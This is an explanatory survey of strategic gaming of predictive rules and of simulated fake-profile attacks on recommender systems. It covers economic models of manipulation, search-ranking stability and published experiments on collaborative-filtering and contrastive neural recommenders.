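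In the school example, raising the bar restores perfect accuracy because every family is willing to spend the same amount. Suppose instead that some families would spend $500 and others nothing. With the bar at 140, a family with 40 books can buy enough to get in, while a family with 110 that buys none loses its place. No other bar would classify every family correctly either.

### How differences in gaming ability hide quality

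Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, build their model around such differences. Each person has a natural level η (eta), which the designer wants to predict, and a gaming ability γ (gamma), which determines how strongly they respond to incentives. On a marketplace, η could be a product's average rating from genuine users, and γ would be high for sellers who are willing to buy fake reviews. The designer sees only the displayed rating x and uses a linear rule:

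prediction = βx + constant

Here β (beta) is the rule's sensitivity, so raising x by one point raises the prediction by β. People want a high prediction, but moving x away from its natural level costs them (x − η)² ÷ (2mγ). The number m is the same for everyone and reflects how easy the data is to manipulate. They keep raising x until the cost of a little more, (x − η) ÷ (mγ), equals the benefit, β. This gives:

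x = η + mβγ

Manipulation therefore adds β × mβγ, or mβ²γ, to the prediction. Doubling β quadruples this amount, because people manipulate twice as much and each unit of manipulation has twice the effect.

Frankel and Kartik measure the designer's loss as the average squared difference between the prediction and η. Substituting the formula for x gives:

prediction − η = mβ²γ − (1 − β)η + constant

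The designer can choose the constant so that the errors average zero, which leaves only their variance. If η and γ are uncorrelated, the variances of the two terms add up. Setting m and the variances of η and γ to 1 gives:

loss = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The (1 − β)² term is the error from giving real differences too little weight, and the β⁴ term is the error from counting gaming as quality. In records from before anyone responded, x equals η, so the historical error is only (1 − β)².

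| How the designer chooses β | β | Historical error | Loss after response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data and predict the average | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Commit to the best rule in advance | 0.59 | 0.168 | 0.289 |
| Retrain until the rule stops changing | 0.68 | 0.101 | 0.318 |
| Fit the old records | 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The rule with no historical error does no better, once people respond, than predicting the same average for everybody.

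Gaming does this damage only because some people do more of it than others. If every seller had the same γ, all ratings would rise by the same amount and the predictor's constant term would remove the increase. Buyers in Dellarocas's "rat race" make the same correction when they subtract the boost they expect. Frankel and Kartik make this point about search engines, whose rankings lose accuracy because some website managers put more effort than others into optimising their pages.

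A designer who notices the loss of accuracy can collect new data and refit the rule. When β is 1, gaming accounts for half the variance of x, so the new fit gives β = 0.5. People then game less, the data becomes more informative, and the next fit gives 0.8. Further rounds give 0.61 and 0.73, and the values settle at about 0.68, where the rule is the best fit to the data it produces.

The designer can still do better by using a lower β than the data seems to justify. Frankel and Kartik divide the loss into information lost to gaming and misuse of the information that remains. At β = 0.68 there is no misuse, so the entire loss of 0.318 is lost information. Lowering β slightly from there causes very little misuse, because misuse is at its minimum, but it immediately reduces gaming. At β = 0.59, the lost information has fallen to 0.258 and misuse has risen to only 0.031.

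They prove that the best linear rule is always less sensitive than a retrained one with positive β, whether or not η and γ are correlated. When η and γ are uncorrelated, the best β is at most about 21 percent below the retrained β.

Keeping β that low takes discipline, because after people have responded to 0.59, a regression on the new data gives 0.74. An analyst who wants a better fit will then raise β, and gaming will increase again. Competition also pushes β up. A single small bank has little influence on how much borrowers game their credit records, so if it underweights those records, it makes worse loans than its rivals. A large search engine or marketplace is better placed to keep β low, because publishers and sellers respond to its rule in particular. A field test in Kenya has tried a related method in practice.

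### When a historically worse predictor does better

Frankel and Kartik's formula can also show what happens when a designer has to choose between two predictors of different historical accuracy. The following example is not in their paper. Suppose that random error with a variance of 1 enters x, perhaps because some raters are careless. The error is unrelated to η and γ, and it does not change anyone's incentive to game, since an extra point of x still raises the prediction by β. It adds β² to both measures:

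historical error = (1 − β)² + β²

loss after response = (1 − β)² + β² + β⁴

The best fit to the old records is now β = 0.5, with a historical error of 0.5. The best fit to the clean data had a historical error of zero, so the predictor built on that data would score better in any test on held-out records. But after people respond, its loss is 1.0, while the noisy predictor's is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.5625.

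The noise helps because it makes the regression rely less on x, which gives people less reason to game. The loss due to gaming drops from 1 to 0.0625, which more than makes up for the added error. A designer who takes the old records at face value would benefit from any amount of noise in this example, although the loss never falls below about 0.53.

| How the designer chooses β | Loss with clean data | Loss with noisy data |
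|---|---|---|
| Fit the old records | 1.000 | 0.5625 |
| Retrain until the rule stops changing | 0.318 | 0.547 |
| Anticipate the response | 0.289 | 0.544 |

The clean data again gives a lower loss than the noisy data once the designer accounts for people's responses, even by simple retraining. The problem is therefore how the designer used the accurate data. Adding noise on purpose would be a poor defence because the designer can lower β directly. Setting β to 0.5 on the clean data gives a loss of 0.3125 without adding random error.

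The reversal also depends on how much gaming ability varies between people. If the variance of γ is v instead of 1, fitting the old records gives a loss of v with clean data and 0.5 + v/16 with noisy data, so the clean predictor is better when v is below about 0.53. The value of 1 is a convenient round number, not a measurement from any platform. Where gaming ability varies little, the predictor with the best historical accuracy is still the right choice.

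The same model can represent growing trust in a predictor. Frankel and Kartik note that m can also stand for the stakes, meaning how much everyone gains from a higher prediction. If twice as many people follow a recommender, a high place on its list is worth about twice as much, so m doubles. If the designer keeps β at 0.59, the loss rises from 0.289 to about 0.65. Lowering β to 0.42, the new optimum, reduces the loss to 0.46, still well above the original. Frankel and Kartik prove that the lowest loss a designer can achieve always rises with m. Accuracy is therefore harder to maintain when more people follow a recommender, unless manipulation also becomes more difficult.

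### Search rankings that never settle

Frankel and Kartik's agents respond only to the rule, but publishers competing for a place in search results also respond to each other. Search engines traditionally rank documents by their estimated probability of being relevant, which is known as the probability ranking principle. For a fixed set of documents, this gives users the best results. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can leave publishers without a stable outcome, meaning a set of documents in which no publisher would gain by changing only its own.

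The proof is easiest to follow with two publishers and documents on a line from 0 to 1. Both publishers would prefer to write a document at 0, but users want one at 1. The search engine sends all its users to the document closest to 1, or splits them equally if the documents tie. A publisher that wins every user gets a payoff of 1, and moving its document to position x reduces that payoff by 0.6x², whether or not it wins any users.

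If both publishers stay at 0, each gets half the users, a payoff of 0.5. A publisher that moves to 0.1 gets all of them at a cost of only 0.006, so its rival moves to 0.2. They can keep overtaking each other until one reaches 1. Matching it would cost the other 0.6 and attract only half the users, so the other returns to 0. The winner is now much closer to what users want than it needs to be, and it can move back to 0.5, keeping every user while cutting its cost from 0.6 to 0.15. The rival can then profitably overtake it again, and the cycle continues.

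Madmon and colleagues attribute the instability to the jump in exposure, since a publisher that gains a tiny lead in relevance goes from no users to all of them. In Nguyen's model, the bonus for a perfect rating creates a similar jump at a single score.

An earlier result is more reassuring. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) proves that under strict relevance ranking, authors who keep making changes that benefit them, one at a time, always reach a stable outcome. In this model, each author chooses one topic from a fixed list, and the quality of an author's writing on each topic never changes.

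In their example, 50 percent of users want topic 1, 30 percent want topic 2 and 20 percent want topic 3. Two authors who are equally good at topic 2 both start there and get 15 percent of users each. One of them is far better than the other at topic 1, so she switches and gets 50 percent. The other then gets all 30 percent who want topic 2. He would lose to her on topic 1 and get only 20 percent on topic 3, so both stay where they are.

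Exposure jumps in this model too, since the best document on a topic gets all of that topic's users. But authors cannot overtake a rival by slightly improving a document, and they save nothing by making it worse. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that no cycle is possible, starting with the most popular topic. An author who is the only best writer on that topic will never leave it, because no other topic has more users. The best quality available on it therefore never falls, and it cannot rise during a cycle, because a cycle must end where it began. They then extend this argument to the less popular topics.

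In Madmon's model, publishers can make small improvements and save money by undoing them. This seems to better describe someone editing an existing page to raise its rank, which can be done one phrase at a time. The earlier model is closer to deciding what a new website should cover.

One remedy is to let exposure rise gradually with relevance. Under the linear ranking that Madmon and colleagues propose, each of two publishers would get this share of the users:

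share = ½ + ½ × (rival's squared distance from 1 − own squared distance from 1)

Under linear ranking, a publisher in the example above does best at about 0.45 wherever its rival is, so both go there and stay. Madmon and colleagues prove that linear ranking always leads to a stable outcome, but recommend it mainly for niche topics with few competitors, because the reward for relevance must shrink as the number of publishers grows.

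They also test softmax ranking, a smoothed form of strict ranking that lets a designer choose how steeply exposure rises with relevance. It isn't guaranteed to settle, and they found a case in which two publishers cycle through four steps. But in simulations with two publishers, it settled nearly every time at suitable settings, and users got more relevant results than under strict ranking. As with a low β, the designer accepts a worse result on today's documents to influence what people do next.

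*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) studies search engines that vary their results to cover different aspects of a query. It finds that two representative ways of doing this can also leave publishers without a stable outcome, and it proposes a way to build varied rankings that guarantees one. The analysis covers only legitimate edits that do not lower a document's quality, so the instability does not depend on spam. When publishers keep rewriting their pages, a ranking's performance on last month's pages may be a poor guide to its performance on this month's.

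### When manipulation carries information

Frankel and Kartik's main result assumes that the designer cares only about η. A college that uses test scores may also value the ability to study for a test, since it could help students in later courses. The college would then want to predict a mixture of the two:

target = (1 − κ) × η + κ × γ

Raising β makes x less informative about η but more informative about γ. When η and γ are uncorrelated and m is 1, the two effects balance at κ ≈ 0.38. The college should use test scores less than a retrained rule would if gaming ability matters less than that, and more if it matters more.

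Manipulation need not destroy any information if it is easier for good candidates than for bad ones. In the standard economic model of signalling, which goes back to Michael Spence in 1973, better candidates manipulate more in equilibrium, so an observer can still tell exactly how good each one is. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible, however, that sellers who buy fake reviews also skimp on quality, which would push the ratings of good and bad products closer together. If such gaming is mild, the best β can be above 1, because the designer needs to widen the differences again. With a correlation of −0.5 between η and γ, this happens when m times the standard deviation of γ is less than a quarter of the standard deviation of η.

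People's responses can also change the outcome being predicted. Hardt and colleagues assume that nothing people do in response to a rule makes them more qualified. That is true when parents buy books nobody reads, but parents might read the new books to their children, who could then do better at school. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) says this assumption is often too restrictive, because the same actions can both change people's features and bring about real improvement.

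*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) recommends using features that cause the outcome rather than features that are only correlated with it. People who change a causal feature can improve their actual result, but the correlation between a non-causal feature and the result shifts as people adapt. For example, a marketplace seller who ships faster to rank higher has improved the service, while one who buys five-star reviews has not. A designer who checks only whether the data changed after launch would count both as gaming.

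### Why hiding the rule can backfire

Keeping the rule secret might seem an easy way to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, went further and showed that partial knowledge can be worse for the designer than full disclosure. They define the price of opacity as follows:

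price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule − error rate when they know the rule

In one of their simulations, people's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and everyone above 0 is qualified. Raising a score costs 1 per point, and people will raise theirs by up to 2 points to be accepted. A designer who expects this sets the cutoff at 2, just as the school required 140 books. If people know the cutoff, everyone who is qualified reaches it and nobody else does.

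Now suppose the bar is secret and everybody believes it is 1.9. Qualified people with lower scores raise them to exactly 1.9, and the rule rejects them. People whose scores are already between 1.9 and 2 think they already pass, so they do nothing and are rejected too. The rule wrongly rejects about 48 percent of the population, although only 0.6 percent have original scores between the real bar and the imagined one. Guessing too high does less harm. If everybody believes the bar is 2.1, only people with original scores between 0 and 0.1, about 4 percent of the population, wrongly conclude that it is out of reach.

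In the simulation, people guessed the rule from a sample of other people's scores and decisions. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when the samples were very small. It levelled off at around 30 points once each person saw about 100 decisions, even though their guesses were by then close to the real rule.

Ghalme and colleagues also simulated how applicants would respond, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Keeping the rule secret reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. Applicants with little information fared worst. The secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified people whom a public rule would have accepted. In practice, these would often be people who knew few earlier applicants.

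These results compare hiding and publishing the same rule, which the designer built for people who know it. A threshold of 2 makes sense only if qualified applicants know they have to reach it. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative, in which case secrecy helps. They also show that the designer could learn a good rule if it knew how applicants would respond to their own guesses about the rule.

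Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, give the designer this advantage by choosing rules that work well given what people believe at the start. Secrecy then helps at first, but people who pool reports of the decisions they received soon identify the hidden rule. On credit-card fraud data, the benefit was gone within 100 reports, even though 5 percent of them were wrong.

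Geary and Gouk propose publishing two different rules and picking one at random for each decision. People who can manage to satisfy either rule, but not both, then have only a 50% chance of being accepted. If that chance isn't worth the effort, they don't try to game either rule. Pooling reports doesn't help them, because nobody can know in advance which rule will apply.

On three datasets, choosing at random between two rules beat the best single rule by 8, 13 and 15 percentage points of accuracy after people responded. These figures are for the best pairs of rules found, at the level of gaming difficulty where random choice helped most in each dataset. Random choice made no difference when gaming was so hard that nobody did it or so easy that everybody could satisfy both rules. It also means that two identical applicants can get different decisions, and it deters gaming only if applicants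 believe the draw is random.

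## Simulated attacks on rating-based recommenders

The models in the last two sections assume a formula for how far manipulation moves a prediction. Computer scientists have measured this by attacking copies of recommenders. They train a recommender on a public set of ratings, usually from MovieLens, and record its predicted ratings for a target item. Then they add fake profiles, retrain it and record the predictions again. The average change is called the prediction shift. Comparing the recommendation lists before and after the attack gives the exposure gain, and comparing the error on hidden ratings shows whether an operator who watches only accuracy would notice the attack.

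Most of the experiments below date from 2004 to 2015 and concern collaborative filters that learn from star ratings. Researchers later applied the same design to neural networks.

### User-based and item-based filtering under attack

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used about a million MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 people. They chose 22 target films, ranging from one that nobody had rated to one with 2,654 ratings. Then they added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts that gave every target a 5. The accounts also rated all the other films, because the recommender used the n/50 correction, which discounts the similarity of people who have rated few of the same items. In one version these other ratings were random numbers around 3.6, the site-wide average. In the other they varied around each film's average, which MovieLens showed to its users.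 Neither version required knowing any individual's tastes.

The median MovieLens user who browsed recommendations stopped within the first 40 films, so Lam and Riedl counted how many of the 22 targets appeared in each user's top 40. The table gives the results for 100 fake accounts, with the "after" figures calculated from the percentage increases in the paper.

| Method | Fake ratings of other films | Prediction shift | Targets in the average top 40, before and after | Rise in mean absolute error |
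|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 0.57 → 10.0 | 0.009 |
| User-based | Near each film's average | 1.30 | 0.57 → 11.5 | 0.019 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.8 | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Near each film's average | 0.47 | 0.24 → 0.5 | 0.010 |

The targets took more than a quarter of the places on the average list under user-based filtering, but less than one place under item-based filtering. Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer the item-based method, which was about as accurate. Increasing the number of neighbours the user-based method consulted from 20 to 500 made it slightly easier to attack, contrary to a colleague's suspicion that it was weak only because it consulted so few.

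In the item-based rows, the attack with the larger prediction shift produced the smaller exposure gain. Raising a film's predicted rating from 2 stars to 3 is a large shift but does not put it on anyone's list, while a small shift can be enough to get a film onto a list if it is already close to the top 40. Researchers who report only prediction shifts may therefore misjudge what a manipulator would gain.

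Films with few ratings were the easiest to push onto user-based lists. In the strongest attack, the number of ratings a film already had accounted for 87 percent of the variation in how much exposure the target films gained. New films start with few ratings, and Lam and Riedl point out that new products often sell at a premium, so the easiest items to promote are also among the most profitable. They undertook the study partly because a MovieLens member suspected that people were promoting new films, but they found no evidence of this in the site's data. Their finding seems to conflict with a report published the same year by Herlocker and colleagues, including Riedl, that such promotion was frequent.

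The attacks barely changed overall accuracy. In 24 experiments, the mean absolute error never rose by more than 0.023. Only 22 of the 3,404 films were targets, so even large errors on them had little effect on the average. In the strongest user-based attack, the targets' predicted ratings changed nearly 70 times as much as the overall error. Still, some of these small rises in error were as large as the differences that researchers treat as meaningful when they compare algorithms, so Lam and Riedl did not conclude that such attacks are invisible.

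The 100 fake accounts were only 1.3 percent of the users, but because each one rated every film, they supplied about a quarter of all the ratings. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could easily spot accounts like these. Later experiments showed that rating a small subset of films could work just as well against user-based filtering.

### Attacks aimed at people with similar tastes

The advantage of item-based filtering soon looked smaller. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) describes attacks that direct fake profiles at one group of users instead of all users.

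The table of Alice's ratings from the first section shows why this works. Many item-based systems subtract each person's average rating before comparing items, and ignore any item whose similarity to the target is negative. Under these rules, only Items 4 and 1 count towards Alice's prediction. Their similarities to the target are 0.80 and 0.29, and she rated them 1 and 5, so the system predicts 2.06. If a fake profile gives a 5 to the target and to Item 1, and a 1 to everything else, Item 4's similarity falls to 0.20, Item 1's rises to 0.63, and the prediction rises to 4.05. A second fake profile makes Item 4's similarity negative, so only Item 1 counts and the prediction becomes 5.

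Someone who had given Item 1 a 1 would now get a prediction of 1. The attack raises the target's predicted rating only for people who like Item 1, but they may be the audience the seller wants.

Mobasher and colleagues tested the idea on a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users. They aimed the attack at people who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of five horror films, including *Psycho* and *Jaws*. The fake profiles gave the highest rating to horror films and the target film, and the lowest to other films. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that about ten such profiles raised the target film's item-based predicted rating for horror fans by 0.6 of a star. The average rating in this dataset is 3.6, so a typical film would rise to 4.2. User-based predictions for the same people rose more.

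The attack's average effect across all users was unremarkable. An operator who looked only at that average would underestimate the attack, especially since horror fans are presumably more likely than other people to act on a recommendation for a horror film.

### Influential users and multiple targets

Seminario's 2015 dissertation, *Evaluating Accuracy and Robustness Impacts of Power User Attacks on Collaborative Recommender Systems*, extends work with David Wilson and studies which users a manipulator would do best to imitate. It ranks users by influence, for example by counting how many other users have each one as a neighbour.

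Influential users help make a recommender accurate. When Seminario removed the top 5 percent of them from a dataset of 10 million ratings, the mean absolute error rose by up to 2.2 percent. In a smaller dataset, removing random users instead made no significant difference. But manipulators can also use this influence. Seminario added a rating of 5 for a new film to the profiles of influential users, and in one test 5 to 10 of these profiles, about 1 percent of all users, were enough to get the film onto a large share of recommendation lists. The recommender is both accurate and sensitive to manipulation because many of its predictions depend on a few people. Some designers therefore limit how much any one rater can influence predictions.

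Seminario also built fake profiles around influential items, most of them popular films. Fifty such profiles promoted one new film in a dataset of 943 users. With the better ways of choosing the popular films, the target reached the top 40 recommendations for 70 to 75 percent of users under user-based filtering and 21 to 22 percent under item-based filtering. Under a third method, which condenses the ratings into a small number of hidden factors, it reached the top 40 for 96 percent of users. Each target had only one honest rating, so fake accounts supplied 50 of its 51 ratings.

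The result for hidden factors is surprising because other researchers had recommended similar methods as a defence. Seminario explains that an earlier study which found them robust had first identified the attackers and excluded them from the calculation. Williams and colleagues found that a different method, which groups users by hidden tastes, resisted the horror attack better than item-based filtering, and its predictions were no worse. Condensing the ratings into a model may therefore help a recommender resist attacks, but does not guarantee that it will.

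Seminario's best-known claim is that item-based filtering, previously considered robust, fails when fake profiles promote many items at once. In one comparison, going from 1 target to 50 increased the share of users who saw at least one target from 22 to 70 percent. The share rose because any of the 50 targets could count as a success, even though an individual target reached fewer users, 18.4 percent instead of 22.5 percent. A seller with a single product therefore gains nothing from the extra targets, but a seller with a large catalogue could benefit. If all 50 targets did equally well, they would take about nine of the 40 places on an average list.

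The attack can also work with few ratings. In a dataset of 100,000 ratings, ten attack profiles with a total of 270 ratings got at least one of ten new films recommended to more than 60 percent of users. The effect was weaker when the targets included established films.

### Trust scores that raise or lower vulnerability

*Is Trust Robust?* provides the most direct evidence that accuracy can make manipulation easier. It studies recommenders that give more weight to users whose past predictions turned out well. To compute a user's trust score for a film, the system predicts other people's ratings of that film using only this user's ratings. The score is the share of those predictions within 1.8 stars of the actual ratings. The recommender ignores users with low scores and weights the others by a combination of trust and similarity.

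Without an attack, the trust-based method's error was 22 percent lower than that of an ordinary user-based filter. The experimenters then added fake profiles that gave *Toy Story* a 5, until the fake profiles made up 15 percent of the system. The ordinary filter's prediction for *Toy Story* rose by 0.8 of a star. The trust-based prediction rose by about twice as much, because the fake profiles had raised each other's trust scores.

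The experimenters then had the system test each user's predictions on 100 selected accounts instead of on everyone. When these accounts were known to be honest, the attack raised the prediction by only 0.2. That is an ideal case, because an operator who knew which accounts were honest could delete the others. But choosing the 100 accounts at random, or for their diversity, kept the rise to about 0.6, which was still less than with the ordinary filter. When there was no attack, all these versions were more accurate than the ordinary filter but less accurate than the original trust method.

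It is not obvious why random selection helped so much. A random hundred accounts should contain about the same proportion of fake accounts as the whole system, so fake accounts should still vouch for each other about as often. The experiment tested the promotion of only one film, which 452 people had already rated. Still, it shows that a change that improves accuracy can make a system easier to manipulate, and that a closely related version can improve both accuracy and resistance to manipulation.

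### A mathematical limit on distortion

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, prove that for some recommenders the average damage from fake data shrinks as a user rates more items. Their main result covers what they call linear methods, which treat the population as a mixture of types of people. Adding fake profiles adds the types that the method would infer from them, in proportion to the fake profiles' share of the data.

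Suppose 10 percent of the profiles are fake. For a new user, the system starts by giving the fake types a weight of 10 percent. The fake types lose weight when they predict the user's ratings less well than the honest types do. If each rating the user enters is twice as likely under the honest types as under the fake ones, the odds in favour of the honest types double with each rating, from 9 to 1 at the start to 288 to 1 after five ratings. The fake types then have a weight of about a third of 1 percent.

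The theorem gives a limit that holds whatever the manipulators do, even if they coordinate and know all the honest ratings. With ratings scaled to run from 0 to 1, r the fake share of the profiles and n the number of items the user has rated:

typical distortion ≤ √( ln(1 ÷ (1 − r)) ÷ 2n )

The typical distortion is the square root of the average squared change in the predictions. With r = 0.1 and n = 21, the limit is about 0.05. Yan and Van Roy apply this limit to a system that predicts only likes and dislikes and is right 80 percent of the time without manipulation. If the system waits until each user has rated 21 items before recommending anything, it will still be right at least 75 percent of the time. If half the profiles were fake, the same guarantee would require 139 ratings per user.

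Nearest-neighbour methods have no such guarantee. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which every honest profile has a fake twin that agrees with it on every film the honest person rated and has wrong ratings for the rest. However many films new users rate, the twins look as similar to them as the honest profiles, and the typical distortion stays at about 0.24.

The theorem gives less protection to a single product, because it limits the average effect over everything the user has rated. If the fake profiles copy honest people's ratings on all items except the target, the user's other ratings never reduce the fake profiles' weight, which stays at 10 percent. The prediction for the target can then rise by up to 0.1, or 0.4 of a star on a five-star scale, however many items the user rates. Yan and Van Roy say that they offer no guarantee for individual products, which are what a seller would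 usually want to promote.

Another experiment compared three methods on 200,000 Netflix ratings, with enough fake profiles added to make up 10, 30 or 50 percent of the total. Among users with long rating histories, the nearest-neighbour method had the highest error on clean data and the most distortion. Naive Bayes, which sorts users into hidden groups and behaves like a linear method when there is enough data, had the lowest error and far less distortion. Greater accuracy thus came with greater robustness in this test, though none of the three methods was as accurate as Netflix's own system at the time. For users with few ratings, naive Bayes lost much of its advantage in robustness.

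### Accuracy and sensitivity side by side

These studies used different data and attacks, so the next table compares methods only within each study. The first study measured exposure, while the others measured changes in predicted ratings.

| Study | Method | Accuracy without fake profiles | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl | User-based | About equal to item-based | 10.9 more targets in the top 40 |
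| | Item-based | About equal to user-based | 0.3 more targets in the top 40 |
| *Is Trust Robust?* | Ordinary user-based | Lowest of the three | Target up 0.8 |
| | Trust, judged on everyone | Highest: error 22 percent below ordinary | Target up about 1.6 |
| | Trust, judged on a random 100 | Between the other two | Target up about 0.6 |
| Yan and Van Roy | Nearest neighbours | Lowest of three methods | Most distortion |
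| | Naive Bayes | Highest of three methods | Much less distortion |
| Williams and colleagues | Item-based | Similar to hidden taste groups | Larger shift among horror fans |
| | Hidden taste groups | Similar to item-based | Smaller shift among horror fans |

In this table, only the step from the ordinary filter to trust scores judged on everyone clearly supports the claim that a more accurate method is easier to manipulate. In the Netflix test the more accurate method was harder to manipulate, and in two other studies methods of similar accuracy differed greatly in their sensitivity to attack. A designer could not have inferred the sensitivity of any of these systems from its accuracy score.

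The differences depend more on how each method uses its data. User-based filtering lets a few accounts that resemble a user determine that user's predictions, and the first trust method also lets those accounts raise their own standing. Naive Bayes gives less weight to patterns that fail to predict a user's other ratings, which should improve accuracy even when there is no attack.

### Tests on reviews flagged as fraudulent

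In all these experiments, the researchers simulated the attacks, choosing how many fake accounts to add and what each would rate. The recommender had no defenses against them. The datasets were also small. Adding fake accounts equal to 15 percent of users takes about 140 accounts in a dataset of 943 people, but 150,000 on a site with a million. Nobody bought anything or paid for a fake profile, so the experiments did not measure follow rate or attack profit.

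Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, in *An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks* (2021), used suspicious accounts from real platforms instead of invented attackers. Their data were Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants, and Amazon reviews of beauty and health products. On Yelp, they counted anyone with at least one review removed by the site's filter as a spammer. On Amazon, they counted anyone who had written a 4- or 5-star review that few readers found helpful. They trained each of five recommenders with and without the spammers' ratings and compared the results.

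Predictions for the affected items changed by 0.09 to 0.16 of a star on average, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 stars in earlier simulations. Shrestha and colleagues doubt that this is enough to promote or demote a product. Items with spam reviews were also about as likely to appear in users' top five recommendations whether or not the spammers were included.

Real spam may be less effective because spammers mostly want to persuade people who read the reviews, not to resemble other users in a recommender's data. In the Amazon beauty data, the average user had rated only 1.5 products, so few accounts could closely resemble anyone. The labels are also imperfect, because an unhelpful rave review is not necessarily fake, and skilled fraud that neither Yelp's filter nor Amazon's readers recognised would count as honest. The large shifts in the early simulations are therefore best read as what a determined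 attacker could achieve against an undefended system, not what usually happens.

Later evidence gives more support to the finding that overall error is a poor way to detect an attack. Four of the five recommenders predict ratings, and each was tested on four datasets. In 15 of these 16 comparisons, removing the spammers changed the error by 0.012 or less. The averages also hid differences between users. On Amazon, spam mostly harmed predictions for the quarter or so of honest users whose ratings were far from the majority's. For honest users with more typical tastes, removing the spammers often made predictions slightly worse, perhaps because the spammers' ratings resembled theirs.

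Shrestha and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether the more accurate recommenders were easier to manipulate, although the researchers did not study this question. The error here is the root mean square error on data without spammers. It penalises large misses more heavily than the mean absolute error does.

| Method | Yelp restaurants: error | Yelp restaurants: shift | Amazon beauty: error | Amazon beauty: shift |
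|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 1.179 | 0.119 | 0.950 | 0.130 |
| Probabilistic matrix factorization | 1.037 | 0.122 | 0.905 | 0.121 |
| FunkSVD | 0.981 | 0.138 | 0.644 | 0.110 |
| Alternating least squares | 0.970 | 0.148 | 0.802 | 0.116 |

The last three methods all describe users and items by hidden factors. For Yelp restaurants, the more accurate a method was, the easier its predicted ratings were to shift. For Amazon beauty products, the order was exactly reversed. The Yelp hotel data roughly follow the restaurant pattern, and the Amazon health data roughly follow the beauty pattern. With only four methods and differences of a few hundredths of a star, neither pattern is strong evidence, and some of the shift would occur whenever a system loses part of its data, whether or not that data is honest. Still, accuracy and sensitivity were related in opposite ways on the two platforms,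 so a designer would have to measure sensitivity on the platform's own data.

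## Simulated attacks on neural and language-model recommenders

Many newer recommenders are neural networks that learn a list of numbers, called a vector, for each user and item. Researchers test them with the same kind of simulated attack they use on older systems. Contrastive training, an extra training goal that designers can add to an existing recommender, was the subject of one of the most direct tests of whether a change made for accuracy also helps manipulators. Earlier work had found that it improves accuracy and makes a system less sensitive to random errors in its data. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Attacks Against Contrastive Recommender Systems* that it also makes obscure items easier to promote.

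### How contrastive training brings obscure items closer to users

Wang and colleagues started with LightGCN, a widely used recommender. In their experiments, it represented each user and each item as a vector of 64 numbers. LightGCN scores an item for a user by multiplying their two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The 50 highest-scoring items form the user's list.

Ordinary training repeatedly picks a user, an item the user has chosen before and an item the user has not, then moves the user's vector towards the chosen item and away from the other. Popular items are the chosen item far more often, so users' vectors gather around them. Obscure items are mostly the unchosen item, so training pushes them away from users. An attacker who wants to move an obscure item back towards users needs a large number of fake interactions, which are expensive and easy to notice.

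Contrastive training makes two slightly different versions of each user's and item's vector, for instance by randomly dropping some of the links between users and items. It rewards the system for making the two versions of the same vector similar and versions of different vectors dissimilar. This pushes the vectors of different users and items apart, which breaks up the clusters around popular items and leaves obscure items closer to more users.

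A hypothetical example shows why this helps a manipulator. Suppose an item needs a score of 0.9 to get onto a certain user's list, and the target item scores 0.1. Fake profiles that add 0.3 raise it only to 0.4, so it stays off the list. After contrastive training, the list might require only 0.6 and the target might already score 0.4, so the same fake profiles would raise it to 0.7 and get it onto the list.

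Wang and colleagues support this account with some mathematics. The singular values of a set of vectors measure how much the vectors vary along each independent direction. For N users and items, if the two versions of each vector are nearly identical, their result is:

contrastive loss < N × (largest singular value)² − sum of all squared singular values + N log N

The method scales every vector to length 1, which fixes the sum of squares at N, so the right-hand side can fall only if the largest singular value falls. The square of that value would be N if all the vectors lay along one line, and N/64 if they spread evenly over 64 directions. Wang and colleagues treat lowering this upper bound as equivalent to lowering the loss, but a lower bound of this kind does not guarantee a lower loss. Their measurements still fit the argument, because the singular values dropped off sharply in plain LightGCN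 and more gradually in all four contrastive versions.

### What happened under attack

The team used data from Douban (Chinese film ratings), Epinions (product reviews), MovieLens and Yelp. On each dataset they promoted ten items drawn at random from the least popular 80 percent. They added one fake account for every 100 honest users and gave each fake account as many interactions as an average user had. In the simplest attack, they picked the accounts' non-target items at random. The table shows the percentage of users who then had a given target item in their top 50, averaged over the targets. Before the attack, every figure was 0.02 percent or lower.

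| Method | Douban | Epinions | MovieLens | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LightGCN | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.0019 |
| SSL4Rec (contrastive) | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.0156 |
| SGL (contrastive) | 0.38 | 1.51 | 0.21 | 0.0094 |
| SimGCL (contrastive) | 0.58 | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.0025 |
| XSimGCL (contrastive) | 0.59 | 1.61 | 0.34 | 0.0020 |

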